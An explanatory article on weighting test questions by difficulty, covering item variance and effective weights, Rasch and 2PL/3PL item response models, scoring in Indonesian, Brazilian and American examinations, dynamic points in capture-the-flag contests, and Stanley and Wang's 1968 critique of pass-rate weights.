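# Weighting test questions by difficulty, in examinations and in scoring AI models

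## Difficulty, discrimination and what a weight does

Difficulty weighting gives a correct answer more credit the fewer test takers get the question right. Some examiners use it to score people, and researchers have borrowed it to compare AI systems, such as translation programs and language models, on large sets of tasks called benchmarks. The theory comes mostly from psychometrics, the statistical study of tests, and the same few concepts apply to both people and AI systems.

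An item is one scored question or task. The simplest kind is scored 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Its pass rate, p, is the share of test takers who score 1, so a low pass rate means the item is hard for that group. Textbooks often call p the "item difficulty", as Hambleton and Jones (1993) do in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*, which is confusing because p rises as the item gets easier. The sum score is the number of correct answers. A weighted score multiplies each item's 0 or 1 by some number of points before adding up, so the sum score is a weighted score in which every item carries one point.

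A test has five questions, with pass rates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Ana answers only the three easiest correctly, and Ben answers only the three hardest correctly. Both have a sum score of 3. Because both got the middle question right, their scores can differ only if the scoring rule gives different credit for Ana's two easy answers than for Ben's two hard ones.

Psychometricians judge a scoring rule mainly by the reliability and validity of the scores it produces. The *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* from ETS (Educational Testing Service, a large American test maker) defines reliability as the tendency of scores to agree across two or more occasions of testing when the test takers' knowledge has not really changed. The usual coefficient estimates the correlation between the scores the same people would get on two such occasions, typically with different editions of the test.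 Validity is defined in the *Assessment Glossary* of NCME, the American professional body for educational measurement, as the degree to which evidence and theory support a specific interpretation of the scores for a given use. Scores on a spelling test may be very reliable and still be almost useless to an engineering school. A change in scoring can also raise reliability while lowering validity. For example, dropping the essays from a history exam would probably make its scores more consistent and the exam a worse test of history.

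### Nominal and effective weight

If a teacher prints "10 points" beside one question and "5 points" beside another, those are the questions' nominal weights. A question's effective weight is its share of the variation in total scores, which can be very different from its nominal weight.

The link between them is the variance, the average squared distance of scores from their mean. For an item scored 0 or 1 the mean is p. A share p of the test takers sits 1 − p above that mean, and a share 1 − p sits p below it, so the variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). For a weighted total, with weights w and item scores x, the textbook formula is

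Var(total) = Σ wᵢ² Var(xᵢ) + Σ wᵢwⱼ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where the second sum runs over every ordered pair of different items. The covariance, Cov, is positive when people who pass one item tend to pass the other as well.

An item that everybody passes has a variance of 1 × 0 = 0, and its covariance with every other item is also zero. Giving it fifty points raises every total by fifty, and no weight, however large, can change the order of the candidates. An item that everybody fails can't affect the order either. Points that everybody gets can still matter when the pass mark is fixed, because an extra fifty will put some candidates above it.

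Between those extremes, p(1 − p) peaks at p = 0.5, so when every item is worth one point, the items of middling difficulty already count most. How much more they count depends on the covariances. The table gives the effective weights of the five questions, at one point each, for three imaginary classes. In the first class, answers to different questions are unrelated. In the second, the answers are perfectly ordered: anyone who gets a question right also gets every easier one right, so Ben's paper would be impossible. In the third, four of the questions keep that order, but whether a student gets the middle one right is a coin toss.

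| Pass rate | Variance | Answers unrelated | Answers perfectly ordered | Ordered, but middle question a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 11% | 11% | 14% |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 25% | 24% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 29% | 29% | 17% |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 25% | 24% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 11% | 11% | 14% |

The first two classes are very different, but the shares are nearly the same in both. In each class, the hardest question counts for little more than a third as much as the middle one. It counts for exactly as much as the easiest, because the variance is the same at pass rates of 0.1 and 0.9. The coin toss still has a pass rate of 0.5, but it has lost much of its influence because it no longer covaries with the other questions. It still contributes about a sixth of the variation in the totals, and that part is due entirely to luck.

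Multiplying a question's points by some factor multiplies its contribution to the variance by the square of that factor. If the teacher of the first class doubles the points for the hardest question, its contribution rises from 0.09 to 0.36, and its share from 11% to 32%. The question that a tenth of the class can answer then contributes more than the question that half of them can.

Each of these shares is the covariance between an item's weighted score and the total, divided by the variance of the total. *Ratings and rankings* (2011), a paper on composite indicators, traces this definition to the psychometricians Stanley and Wang in 1968. The shares always add up to 1, but some can be negative. Suppose stronger candidates tend to miss a hard item, perhaps because the answer key is wrong. If the item's variance is 0.09 and its covariances with the other items add up to −0.12, its covariance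 with the total is −0.03, and the people who earn the point tend to have lower totals. *Ratings and rankings* gives the possibility of negative values as a reason not to read effective weights as portions of the variance at all. Carlson (2014) makes a more general point in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*, which is that the unique contribution of one part of a test to the total variance is unambiguously defined only if the parts are uncorrelated. On a test of one subject, they hardly ever are. The percentages above are therefore best taken as a guide to which items matter more, and roughly by how much.

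Even when all the components are first put on the same scale, their contributions to the total may not match their weights. Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, simulated five indicators with equal variances and gave two of them a weight of 2 and the rest a weight of 1. The favoured pair should have shared four times as much variance with the total as the others. They did when the correlations among the indicators were nearly equal, but not when the correlations varied widely. The paper's remedy adjusts the scores by the inverse of the correlation matrix, which makes the contributions match the chosen weights exactly. This suits an index whose designer has firm reasons for the weights. An examiner should be warier of it, because with equal weights it would make the coin-toss question count as much as the others, even though an item's correlation with the rest of the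 test is a large part of the evidence that it measures anything.

### Ability and the item curve

An item's pass rate is the share of one group that answered it correctly. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that instead describe an item by the chance of a correct answer at each level of ability. Ability, written θ, is the unobserved level that the test makers want to estimate. The word can mislead, because θ need not measure a skill. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) treats language models as the test takers, prompts as the items and safe responses as the correct answers, so "ability" there means a tendency to respond safely.

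The models' main assumption, as Livingston (2020) explains in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, is that a test taker's chance on any item depends on only one of their characteristics, their ability. A history test with some items on government and some on art does not strictly meet this assumption, though it may come close enough. The models also assume that, among people of the same ability, those who get one item right are no more or less likely to get another right.

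Plot the chance of success against ability and the result is the item curve. It is S-shaped: nearly flat among the weakest test takers, steep somewhere in the middle, and flat again as success becomes almost certain. The three common models differ in how much they let this curve vary from item to item. The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, has one number per item, the two-parameter logistic model (2PL) has two, and the three-parameter model (3PL) has three:

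Rasch: P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

2PL: P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

3PL: P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted these item response models, which psychometricians have long used for people, to the answers of about a hundred language models. Harris (1989), in *Comparison of 1-, 2-, and 3-Parameter IRT Models*, wrote the item response models with an extra constant of 1.7 in front of *a*, which changes only the units of *a*.

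The difficulty b is the item's place on the ability scale. Under both the Rasch model and the 2PL, a test taker whose ability equals b has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Under the Rasch model, that chance rises to 73% at one unit above b and 88% at two units above. Raising b shifts the curve of success probability against ability to the right without changing its shape. Analysts usually set the scale so that ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and most values of b then fall between −3 and +3.

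The discrimination a sets how steep the curve is around b. With a = 0.5, moving from one unit below the difficulty to one unit above raises the chance of success from 38% to 62%. With a = 2, the same move raises it from 12% to 88%, so a right answer is much better evidence about which side of b the test taker is on. But a steep item gives an examiner very little information about people far above its difficulty, who will nearly all pass, or far below it, who will nearly all fail.

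The guessing parameter c raises the lower limit of the curve to allow for multiple-choice items that a test taker can get right without knowing the answer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains it intuitively: either the person knows the answer, or the person guesses and succeeds with probability c. Blind guessing among four options would give a c of 0.25, but in practice c is often lower, probably because question writers base the wrong options on common mistakes. Guessing also changes the meaning of b slightly, because the chance of success at θ = b becomes (1 + c)/2, or 60% when c is 0.2.

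Harris worked through an item with a = 1.12, b = 1.21 and c = 0.12. For an examinee with θ = 1.0, slightly below the item's difficulty, the formula with the 1.7 scaling factor gives a probability of a correct answer of 0.12 + 0.88/2.49, or about 0.47.

The choice of model depends partly on whether the items discriminate equally, as the Rasch model assumes. Harris thought that few tests, if any, strictly meet that condition. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that the fitted values of a vary roughly tenfold within each of its eight benchmarks, and that statistical tests reject equal discrimination on all of them. Livingston grants that the assumption is often false but finds that the Rasch model still works fairly well most of the time. The Rasch model also needs less data, which he estimates from expert opinion as at least 150 responses per item, compared with 250 for the 2PL. The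 choice affects scores because, of the three models, only the Rasch model gives the same result whether ability is estimated from the pattern of right and wrong answers or from the number of right answers.

Estimates of difficulty (b) may be more reliable than estimates of discrimination (a). Dhar and colleagues fitted the 2PL separately to eleven language versions of the same 250 mathematics problems, then measured how well the versions agreed in ranking the problems, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination.

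### Why a pass rate is not a difficulty

The pass rate p depends on who sat the test as well as on the item's difficulty b, because p is the item curve averaged over those test takers. Take a Rasch item with b = 0. Test takers at θ = 1 pass it 73% of the time, and test takers at θ = −1 pass it 27% of the time. A class with eighty of the weaker test takers and twenty of the stronger has a pass rate of 0.36. A class with the reverse mix has a pass rate of 0.64. The item and its curve are the same in both classes, but a rule that gives more weight to items with lower pass rates would weight this one much more heavily in the weaker class.

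Hambleton and Jones regard this invariance, one curve for every group, as perhaps the most important difference between IRT and the older theory built on pass rates. It holds only where the model fits the data. The value of b also still depends partly on the group, because software commonly uses the sample at hand to set the zero and unit of the ability scale. Analysts must therefore put two sets of estimates on a common scale before comparing them.

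When items differ in discrimination, their order of difficulty can depend on the group. For example, a steep item (a = 2, b = 0.8) is slightly easier, as measured by b, than a shallow one (a = 0.5, b = 1). But in a class where everybody has θ = 0, 38% pass the shallow item and only 17% pass the steep one. In a class where everybody has θ = 2, 62% pass the shallow item and 92% pass the steep one. The first class would therefore give the larger difficulty bonus to the steep item and the second to the shallow item, although both sets of pass rates would be correct. This cannot happen under the Rasch model, because its curves never cross, so the item with the lower b always has the higher pass rate.

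### Who did better, Ana or Ben?

The pass rates in the example are specific to one class, and they don't measure how sharply each question separates strong pupils from weak ones. Five answers are also weak evidence of a pupil's ability. Harris generated answers to a fourteen-item test from known abilities, and an examinee with θ = 0.64 got 6 right while a less able one with θ = −0.47 got 7. Part of the disagreement over weights is about whether a score should reflect performance on the test or the candidate's underlying ability.

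There are three main views on how much credit a question should carry. The first gives harder questions more credit because fewer people can do them. The second gives each question credit according to what it reveals about ability, which need not depend on its difficulty. The third gives every question the same credit. Each view leads to a different answer for Ana and Ben.

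## How real examinations use difficulty in their scores

Only some examinations give more credit for hard questions. Indonesia's entrance test for state universities adopted such a rule in 2018, which would favor Ben. Brazil's national secondary-school examination also takes difficulty into account, but it would give Ana the higher mark. The multiple-choice part of the American bar examination would give them the same score, because it uses difficulty only to make different editions of the test comparable. Other examiners fix the points for each question in advance, sometimes for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

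### Weights calculated after the test

Before 2018, the Indonesian test, the SBMPTN, gave 4 points for a right answer, 0 for a blank and −1 for a wrong answer. Ana and Ben would each have scored 10, with three right answers and two wrong ones. Blind guessing on questions with five options gained nothing on average, because in every five attempts a guesser could expect to gain 4 points from one right answer and lose 4 from four wrong ones.

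*Jangan Salah, Ini Sistem Penilaian Baru SBMPTN 2018*, a notice from the State University of Surabaya (Unesa), describes the three-stage procedure that replaced this rule. The organisers first gave each right answer 1 and each wrong or blank answer 0. They then applied item response theory to the answers of everybody who sat the test that year to estimate each question's characteristics, including its difficulty relative to the others. Finally, they used those characteristics to calculate each candidate's score, giving harder questions more weight. Two candidates with the same number of right answers could therefore get different scores. Nobody could be sure during the test which questions would carry the most weight, because the organisers sorted them into easy, medium and hard only afterwards.

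Under the new rule, a wrong answer scored no lower than a blank, so candidates no longer risked losing marks by guessing. Each score also came to depend partly on how other candidates answered. If cramming schools had drilled one topic that year, the questions on it would have looked easier and been worth fewer marks, even for candidates who had not attended a cramming school.

The notice mentions item response theory but gives no model or formula, so it is not entirely clear what the organisers did. Item response theory does not automatically give more credit for hard questions. The Rasch model could not have produced different scores for the same number of right answers, because its scores depend only on that number. The organisers must have used a model with more parameters or added their own difficulty weights. If they used the 2PL or 3PL model, the claim that harder questions earned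 more marks was probably a simplification for the public.

It is also unclear whether today's test works this way. Kemristekdikti (2018), the ministry then responsible for higher education, announced that a new testing body would take over in 2019 and that only the computer-based version, the UTBK, would remain. SNPMB's *Konferensi Pers Hasil Seleksi Nasional Berdasarkan Tes (SNBT) 2026* (2026), a presentation by the current organisers, confirms that selection still rests on UTBK scores, but does not explain how the items count towards them. It reports that 871,496 people registered for the 2026 selection and 256,369 won a place. SNPMB's *Buku 03 POB Pengembangan Sistem dan Pelaksanaan UTBK SNBT 2024* (2025) lists the volumes of the 2024 operating rules, which cover scoring in a separate volume.

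UPAP UGM, a unit of the psychology faculty at Indonesia's Gadjah Mada University, argues against the sum score, which counts right answers. When the questions are equally difficult, it says, this is like asking athletes to clear the same bar repeatedly, which measures their stamina more than how high they can jump. The sum score also rewards candidates who look for the easy questions and do as many of those as they can. UPAP UGM concedes that a good spread of difficulty reduces the problem, because a candidate then can't reach a high total without solving some hard questions. But it still holds that somebody who solves five hard questions should score higher than somebody who solves five easy ones. Brazil's examiners use the same theory but give the higher score to the candidate who solves the five easy ones.

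### Scoring the pattern of answers

The Brazilian examination, the ENEM, consists of 180 multiple-choice questions and an essay. *Enem 2026* (Almeida, 2026) reports that Inep, the government institute that runs it, still scores the multiple-choice questions with item response theory and considers how coherent a candidate's answers are. Human markers grade the essay separately. Inep adopted item response theory in 2009, the year the government began allocating places at public universities through a national system based on ENEM marks.

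Inep's guide *Entenda a sua nota no Enem* (2012) tries to explain the marks to candidates, who find them puzzling. Each of the four subject areas has 45 questions and its own scale. A mark of 500 is the average performance of public-school students who finished secondary school in 2009, and 100 points equal one standard deviation of their marks. Inep uses the three-parameter model and the results of earlier testing to place every question on its subject area's scale.

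The guide gives an example in which two participants, A and B, each get five of ten questions right. A gets the five easiest right and scores 480, while B gets the five hardest right and scores 310. B's score is 170 points, or 1.7 standard deviations, lower, even though B's right answers look more impressive.

Inep's explanation assumes that knowledge is cumulative, so that complex skills require simpler ones. It compares the candidate to a hurdler who has cleared 80 centimetres in training, and who should therefore clear lower hurdles easily and start to struggle at higher ones. A's answers fit this pattern. If B's ability were high, B would very probably have got the easy questions right too, so the model treats B's right answers to the hard ones as likely guesses. The guessing parameter makes this possible by lowering the value of a right answer to a hard question when the candidate's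 other answers suggest low ability.

According to Inep, a right answer always raises the mark, but raises it less when it doesn't fit the candidate's other answers. Inep therefore advises candidates never to leave a question blank. Popular accounts sometimes overstate the effect of inconsistent answers. A Gazeta do Acre, a Brazilian newspaper, quotes a mathematics teacher who tells candidates that they won't get the points for a hard question if they miss an easy one.

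Hard questions also matter a good deal for the strongest ENEM candidates, because once they have answered the easier questions correctly, only the harder ones can raise their mark. The highest possible mark in a paper depends on its questions rather than being fixed at 1,000, and it tends to be lower when many of them are easy.

Inep's explanation is weakest where it claims that harder questions build on easier ones. The claim fits the guide's pair of science questions. One, at 697 on the scale, asks which fuel yields the most energy given its density and heat of combustion, and the other, at 650, asks for the density of some samples. A candidate who can do the first should be able to do the second. But the same scale includes a question on refraction in unusual materials, which is also harder than the density question. A pupil with a good physics teacher and a poor chemistry teacher could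 easily get the refraction question right and the density question wrong without guessing at either. The model has only one ability per subject area, so it can't distinguish this pupil from one who guessed the harder answer. A few such results among 45 questions probably do little harm, but they do somewhat lower the score of a pupil who learned the syllabus unevenly.

UPAP UGM also uses a sporting comparison. It argues that a high jumper who clears two metres can presumably clear anything lower, so a score should reflect the highest level of difficulty a candidate can manage. This is compatible with Inep's example because UPAP UGM is writing about adaptive tests, in which a computer chooses harder questions for candidates who are doing well. Somebody who faces five hard questions in such a test has usually reached them by answering easier ones correctly, whereas Inep's participant B knocked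 over the five lowest hurdles.

In the Rasch model, a candidate's estimated ability depends on how difficult their questions were as well as how many they got right. Suppose one candidate faces five questions of difficulty 1, another faces five of difficulty −1, and each gets three right. The usual estimate of ability is the level at which a candidate would be expected to get three of the five right, which is 0.41 above the difficulty of the questions. The first candidate's estimate is therefore 1.41 and the second's is −0.59. If both had faced all ten questions and got the same number right, their estimates would have been equal.

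The digital SAT, the American college admissions test, adapts to the candidate and scores the pattern of answers. The College Board's *Digital SAT Suite of Assessments Technical Manual* (2024) describes the design. Each of the two sections (Reading and Writing, and Math) is split into two modules. The first contains a mix of easy, medium and hard questions. The testing software on the candidate's device makes a provisional estimate of ability from the answers, then selects a second module that is on average either harder or easier than the first. Both versions of the second module contain questions at every level of difficulty.

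The College Board calculates a final estimate of a candidate's ability in each section from both modules together. It finds the ability that makes the candidate's pattern of right and wrong answers most probable, given the statistics of the questions, and converts it to a scale from 200 to 800. The College Board's *How Are Scores Calculated?* says that two students with the same number of right answers in a section may earn different scores, depending on the characteristics of the questions they got right, including difficulty. The score also depends on the probability that the pattern of answers reflects guessing. A student who answers harder questions correctly is not guaranteed a higher score than one who answers the same number of easier questions correctly.

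A student can get fewer questions right and still score higher if the questions are harder. The College Board's *Why Is My SAT Score Lower Than I Expected?* describes a hypothetical student who retakes the test, answers 30 of the 44 mathematics questions correctly and receives 590, a higher score than the first time, when the student got more questions right. A raw count would be misleading in any case, because four of the 44 are trial questions that don't affect the score, and students can't tell which they are.

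The easier and harder modules allow different ranges of scores. The College Board says that no student gains or loses merely by being sent to one or the other, and that either can lead to its benchmark for college readiness. In mathematics that benchmark is 530. According to the College Board's chart, the easier route stops only slightly above it, while the harder route goes up to 800. A strong student who has a bad first half therefore can't reach the top scores, however well the second half goes. Few students are likely to be in that position, but for them the early questions matter more than the later ones for a reason unrelated to the questions' difficulty.

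### Points fixed in advance

The simplest way to weight questions differently is to set the points beforehand and tell the candidates. Silva (2024), in *A incompatibilidade da Teoria de Resposta ao Item com processos seletivos públicos*, quotes several official notices of Brazilian university tests that do this. In 2020 the Federal University of Minas Gerais announced a test of forty questions. The ten questions in Portuguese and the ten in mathematics were worth 3 points each, and the other twenty were worth 1.5 each, so half the questions accounted for 60 of the 90 points.

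The university weighted questions by subject, so a very easy mathematics question earned twice as many points as a very hard history question. Portuguese and mathematics probably affected the totals even more than their points suggest, because a question's own contribution to the variance grows with the square of its points. If all forty questions had the same variance before weighting and the answers were uncorrelated, these two subjects would account for 80% of the variance in the totals, but only 67% of the points. Real answers are correlated, which would bring the figure closer to 67%.

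Points can also depend on the type of question. Under the University of Brasília's 2012 notice, a right answer to one type earned 1 point and a wrong answer lost 1 point. A right answer to another type earned 2 points, and a wrong answer carried no penalty. A candidate who had read the notice could guess freely on the second type and be more careful with the first. Candidates in Indonesia in 2018 knew that hard questions would earn more, but had to guess which ones the organisers would later classify as hard.

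Setters could use the same method to reward difficulty by printing more points beside the questions they expect few people to solve. Candidates could then plan their time around the extra points. However, the extra points would reflect how hard the setters expected a question to be, not how hard candidates found it. If a question with extra points turned out to be easy, the setters would have to award the points anyway or change the rules after the test.

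### Equal points, with difficulty handled by equating

Difficulty can matter to examiners even when they don't want to reward hard questions. A professional licensing test needs new questions each time, or candidates would learn the old ones, and some editions turn out harder than others. Without adjustment, candidates who sat a harder edition would need more skill to pass. Equating adjusts scores statistically to correct for these differences in difficulty.

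Albanese (2015), then director of testing at the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), explains how this works in the Multistate Bar Examination, the 200-question multiple-choice part of the American bar examination for future lawyers. Pass rates alone don't show how difficult an edition is, because the candidates also change. About 60% of February candidates are retaking the test, compared with fewer than 20% in July, and retakers tend to do worse. The same question often has a pass rate 5 to 10 percentage points higher in July than in February.

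The NCBE solves this by including a small set of questions from earlier editions in each new examination. These questions cover the subjects in about the same proportions as the whole test. The NCBE doesn't edit them, and it keeps them as close as possible to their old positions in the booklet. If this year's candidates do worse on them than earlier candidates did, this year's group must be weaker, since the questions are the same.

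A simplified example shows how this separates differences in candidates' ability from differences in question difficulty. Suppose an earlier group got 65% right on the reused questions and 66% on the rest of its test, while this year's group got 60% on the reused questions and 58% on the new ones. This year's candidates seem to be about 5 points weaker, so the earlier group would probably have got about 63% on the new questions. It got 66% on the questions they replaced, which suggests that the new ones are about 3 points harder. The same number of right answers should therefore earn a slightly higher reported score this year.

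An adjustment based on averages assumes that the difference is the same for strong and weak candidates, which Albanese says is not usually the case. The NCBE therefore fits the three-parameter model to the whole test, which gives each reused question a second set of parameters to compare with the set from its earlier use. The analysts rescale the new estimates so that the two sets give results that match as closely as possible, then rescale the other questions in the same way. If a reused question now works differently, perhaps because it has leaked or the law is better known, they stop using it as a link and treat it like any other question.

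A table converts the number of right answers into a scaled score. Two candidates who sit the same edition and get the same number right therefore receive the same score, whichever questions they solved, so Ana and Ben would tie. The NCBE uses the same three-parameter model as Inep, but only to compare editions.

Each edition links back to earlier ones in an unbroken chain that starts in July 1972. Scores have to stay comparable when the content of the test changes, and Albanese reports one check on this. When the NCBE added civil procedure to the examination in February 2015, it equated the scores both with and without the new questions. The average scaled score was 136.17 with them and 136.18 without. This suggests that the scale as a whole held steady, although individual candidates' scores could still have moved up or down.

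An examination can use equating and pattern scoring together. The College Board puts all SAT questions on a common scale before using them, so it can compare students who have seen almost entirely different questions.

### Can candidates check their scores?

Silva, a Brazilian lawyer, argues that item response theory is incompatible with Brazilian law on public selection. The argument depends on a change in the ENEM's purpose. When the examination began in 1998, it mainly assessed secondary education, and only two universities used it for admissions. By 2024 its marks decided who would get 264,181 places at 127 institutions. Silva accepts that officials assessing schools may choose whatever statistical method seems best, but argues that selection for scarce public places should follow the same rules as a competition for civil service jobs.

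Silva reads those rules as requiring that candidates know beforehand what each answer is worth and can check the result afterwards. Conventional scoring meets both conditions. The notice states the points, and a candidate who suspects a mistake can compare the answers with the official key and add up the total, without estimating any parameters. The ENEM meets neither condition. *Nota do Enem 2026* (Albuquerque, 2026) tells candidates that they can check their answers against the key but can't work out their score from it alone.

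Silva also objects when people who have sat different tests compete for the same places, as happens when Inep holds a second sitting of the ENEM. In 2024 a disaster in the state of Rio Grande do Sul forced the government to postpone a large civil service examination. Officials later decided that if a future emergency required a separate test, those who took it would compete for additional posts, and Silva thinks this was right. Equating is meant to make such comparisons fair, and the American bar examination uses it twice a year. But candidates have to take the statistics on trust, and Silva thinks the law doesn't allow the state to ask that of them.

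Inep's guide, published twelve years before Silva's article, addresses some of the same issues. In it, Inep accepts that candidates have a right to know and understand how the examination is marked. It argues that some questions reveal more about a candidate than others, so counting them all equally would lose information. Three teams of specialists calculate the marks independently and compare their results. Inep also insists that a candidate's mark does not depend on how others perform, because earlier testing determines each question's position on the scale.

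This last point is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness. Indonesia's organisers could not have made it in 2018, because they took the weights from that year's own candidates. The three teams make an arithmetical error very unlikely, but Silva has the stronger case on this part of the objection, because the teams all work for Inep and don't help a candidate who distrusts the institute to check the mark.

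Scoring can also be opaque when every question is worth one point. Candidates for the American bar know that each question counts the same, but the NCBE can produce the conversion table only after analysing the answers, so nobody knows in advance how many right answers they need to pass. The NCBE must also keep its reused questions secret so that they can still link one edition to another, whereas Brazilian candidates can at least check every answer against the published key.

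An institute could let outsiders recompute its marks by publishing every question's parameters and the scoring program after the examination. This would not meet Silva's demand that candidates know beforehand what an answer is worth. Under the three-parameter model, the amount a right answer adds to the mark depends on the candidate's other answers, so the institute would have no fixed number of points to announce.

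## The case for giving harder questions more credit

Ben solved two questions that most of the class could not. People who favour difficulty weighting think this is a greater achievement than Ana's two easy answers and should earn a higher score. The usual formula sets each question's weight at 1 − p, the share of test takers who failed it. The five questions are then worth 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 points, from easiest to hardest. Ana scores 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.9, and Ben scores 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 2.1.

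In *Scoring Methods for Multiple Choice Tests*, Yaşar, Kula Kartal and Aybek (2021) applied this formula to a 34-question midterm taken by 431 students at a Turkish university. About 95% of the students passed the easiest question and 10% passed the hardest, so the hardest was worth roughly seventeen times as much. One student with 21 right answers scored 6.50, higher than another with 22, who scored 6.47. The scores were almost as reliable with the weights (0.721) as without them (0.725).

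The main argument for such weights is that harder questions demand more. Nurjanah, Iqbal and colleagues (2025), in *Score conversion methods with modern test theory approach*, assume that pupils who can solve difficult questions can also solve easy ones. If such a pupil gets an easy question wrong, the researchers attribute the mistake to something other than ability, such as accidentally marking the wrong option. On this assumption, Ben's two misses were slips, and a sum score of 3 understates what he can do.

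MikeMirzayanov, the founder of the programming-contest site Codeforces, made a similar argument about thirteen years ago. Suppose Bob solves an easy problem, while Peter solves the same problem and a very hard one. Peter's solution to the easy problem then fails the final tests, which run after coding ends. Each is left with one solved problem, and if the two problems carry equal points, Peter ranks below Bob because he solved his later. MikeMirzayanov thought this unfair, and extra points for the hard problem would put Peter ahead.

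Weights also separate people who would tie on a sum score. Five questions at one point each allow only six totals, while the 1 − p weights in the example allow 24. This matters to a university with one place left and several candidates on the same mark. It matters most among the strongest candidates, who have all solved the easy questions and differ only on the hard ones. But the weights also create some strange ties. Ana scores 0.9 for three right answers, and a classmate who solved only the hardest question would score the same.

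Finally, extra credit gives people a reason to be ambitious, whereas the sum score, as UPAP UGM complains, rewards looking for the easy questions.

Nurjanah and colleagues turned these ideas into a method that teachers could run in a spreadsheet. They fitted the Rasch model to 400 eighth-grade pupils' answers to ten multiple-choice mathematics questions. They then added 3 to each question's difficulty, b, to make all the values positive, and rescaled the results so that they totalled 100 points. The easiest question (b = −1.03) was worth 7.77 points and the hardest (b = 0.18) was worth 12.57.

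The method also corrects for guessing. If a pupil's modelled chance of answering a question correctly is below 25%, a right answer counts as a guess and earns a quarter of the points. A pupil with an ability of −0.5 has a 24% chance on the hardest question, so a right answer earns 3.14 points instead of 12.57. Pupils whose other answers are weak therefore lose much of the reward for hard questions. Brazil's examiners treat participant B in roughly the same way.

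### Points that fall as more people solve a problem

Difficulty weighting is routine in capture-the-flag (CTF) computer-security contests. In the most common format, players attack deliberately vulnerable programs or solve other puzzles to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, which they submit for points. Many organisers use dynamic scoring, in which a challenge loses value each time another team solves it.

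The documentation page CTFd's *Dynamic Value* gives the formula that one popular contest platform uses. The organiser chooses an initial value, a minimum value, and the number of solves at which the challenge reaches the minimum, which CTFd calls the decay. The value is then

value = initial − (initial − minimum) × (solves / decay)²

rounded up to a whole number, and it never drops below the minimum. With an initial value of 500, a minimum of 100 and a decay of 50, a challenge is worth 484 points after ten solves, 400 after 25 and 244 after 40. The new value also applies to everyone who solved the challenge earlier, so all its solvers end up with the same number of points for it. CTFd introduced the feature because challenge designers often misjudge how difficult their challenges are and how many points to give them.

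A linear scoring rule comes closer to the 1 − p formula. Under SHEcurity CTF's *Scoring Formula* (2026), the rules of a university contest, a challenge starts at 500 points and loses 10 for each solve after the first until it reaches 100. With exactly 51 participants, a challenge would be worth 510 × (1 − p) points until it reached that minimum. But the rule depends on the number of solvers, not their share of the participants. With 200 participants, a challenge would fall to 100 points once about a fifth of them had solved it, and would still be worth 100 if everybody did.

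Codeforces experimented with a rule that rises more steeply for the rarest successes than the 1 − p formula, where p is the share of people who solve a problem. A problem was worth 500 points if more than half the contestants solved it and 1,000 if between a quarter and a half did. Each further halving added 500 points, up to 3,000. Under this rule, a problem that one person in ten can solve would be worth 2,000 points, and a problem that one in a hundred can solve would be worth 3,000. The 1 − p formula gives them 0.9 and 0.99, so it barely distinguishes hard problems from extremely hard ones. Solver counts don't determine how much extra credit rarity deserves, so supporters of difficulty weighting still have to decide that.

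The Codeforces rule also changed a problem's value in large steps. One user pointed out that a problem solved by 50 of 100 contestants would be worth 1,000 points, but a 51st solver would cut it to 500. MikeMirzayanov later introduced smaller steps of 250 points.

In a security course at Georgia Tech, a student's grade depends partly on how many other teams solve the same challenges. The last assignment is TKCTF, a 24-hour contest scheduled for 4 and 5 December 2026. Each challenge is worth up to 500 points and loses up to half its value as more teams solve it, while challenges written by the staff count double. The winning team gets 400 class points, and every other team gets 20 for solving at least one challenge plus a share of the remaining 380 in proportion to its contest score.

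### Stanley and Wang's objection

In 1968 Stanley and Wang pointed out a problem with a single set of weights that rises with difficulty. Such weights give more credit for passing a hard question than an easy one, but they also penalise missing the hard one more.

The formula takes into account how rare a success is, but not how rare a failure is. This is easier to see by starting from the maximum of 2.5 points and subtracting what each pupil lost. Ana lost 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 points by missing the two hardest questions, while Ben lost only 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 by missing the two easiest. Yet Ben's failure on the easiest question ought to be more worrying, because nine pupils in ten passed it. Ana's failure on the hardest is very weak evidence against her, since nine in ten failed it too.

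Stanley and Wang's alternative adds 1 − p to a candidate's score for passing a question and subtracts p for failing it. Passing the hardest question (p = 0.1) adds 0.9, while failing it subtracts only 0.1. For the easiest (p = 0.9), passing adds 0.1 and failing subtracts 0.9.

| Pass rate | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| 0.7 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | +0.7 |
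| 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ana and Ben tie, and this is not a coincidence. Let x be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. An item then contributes

qx − p(1 − x) = (1 − p)x − p + px = x − p

Under this rule, a candidate's total is the sum score minus the sum of the pass rates. The sum of the pass rates is the same for every candidate (2.5 in this class, which is also the average sum score), so subtracting it can't change anybody's rank. The rule therefore ranks people exactly as equal weights do, even though its formula includes each item's pass rate.

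The reason is that only the gap between the points for a pass and the points for a fail can affect the ranking. Suppose an item gives u points for a pass and v for a fail. A candidate's score on it is v + (u − v)x, where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so every candidate gets the v. Under Stanley and Wang's rule, the gap is q + p = 1 for every item. Under the 1 − p formula, it is 0.9 for the hardest question and 0.1 for the easiest. An examiner who scores each item separately can't make success on hard questions count for more without making failure on them count for more too. Separating the two requires the credit for one answer to depend on the other answers, as it does in the guessing correction of Nurjanah and colleagues.

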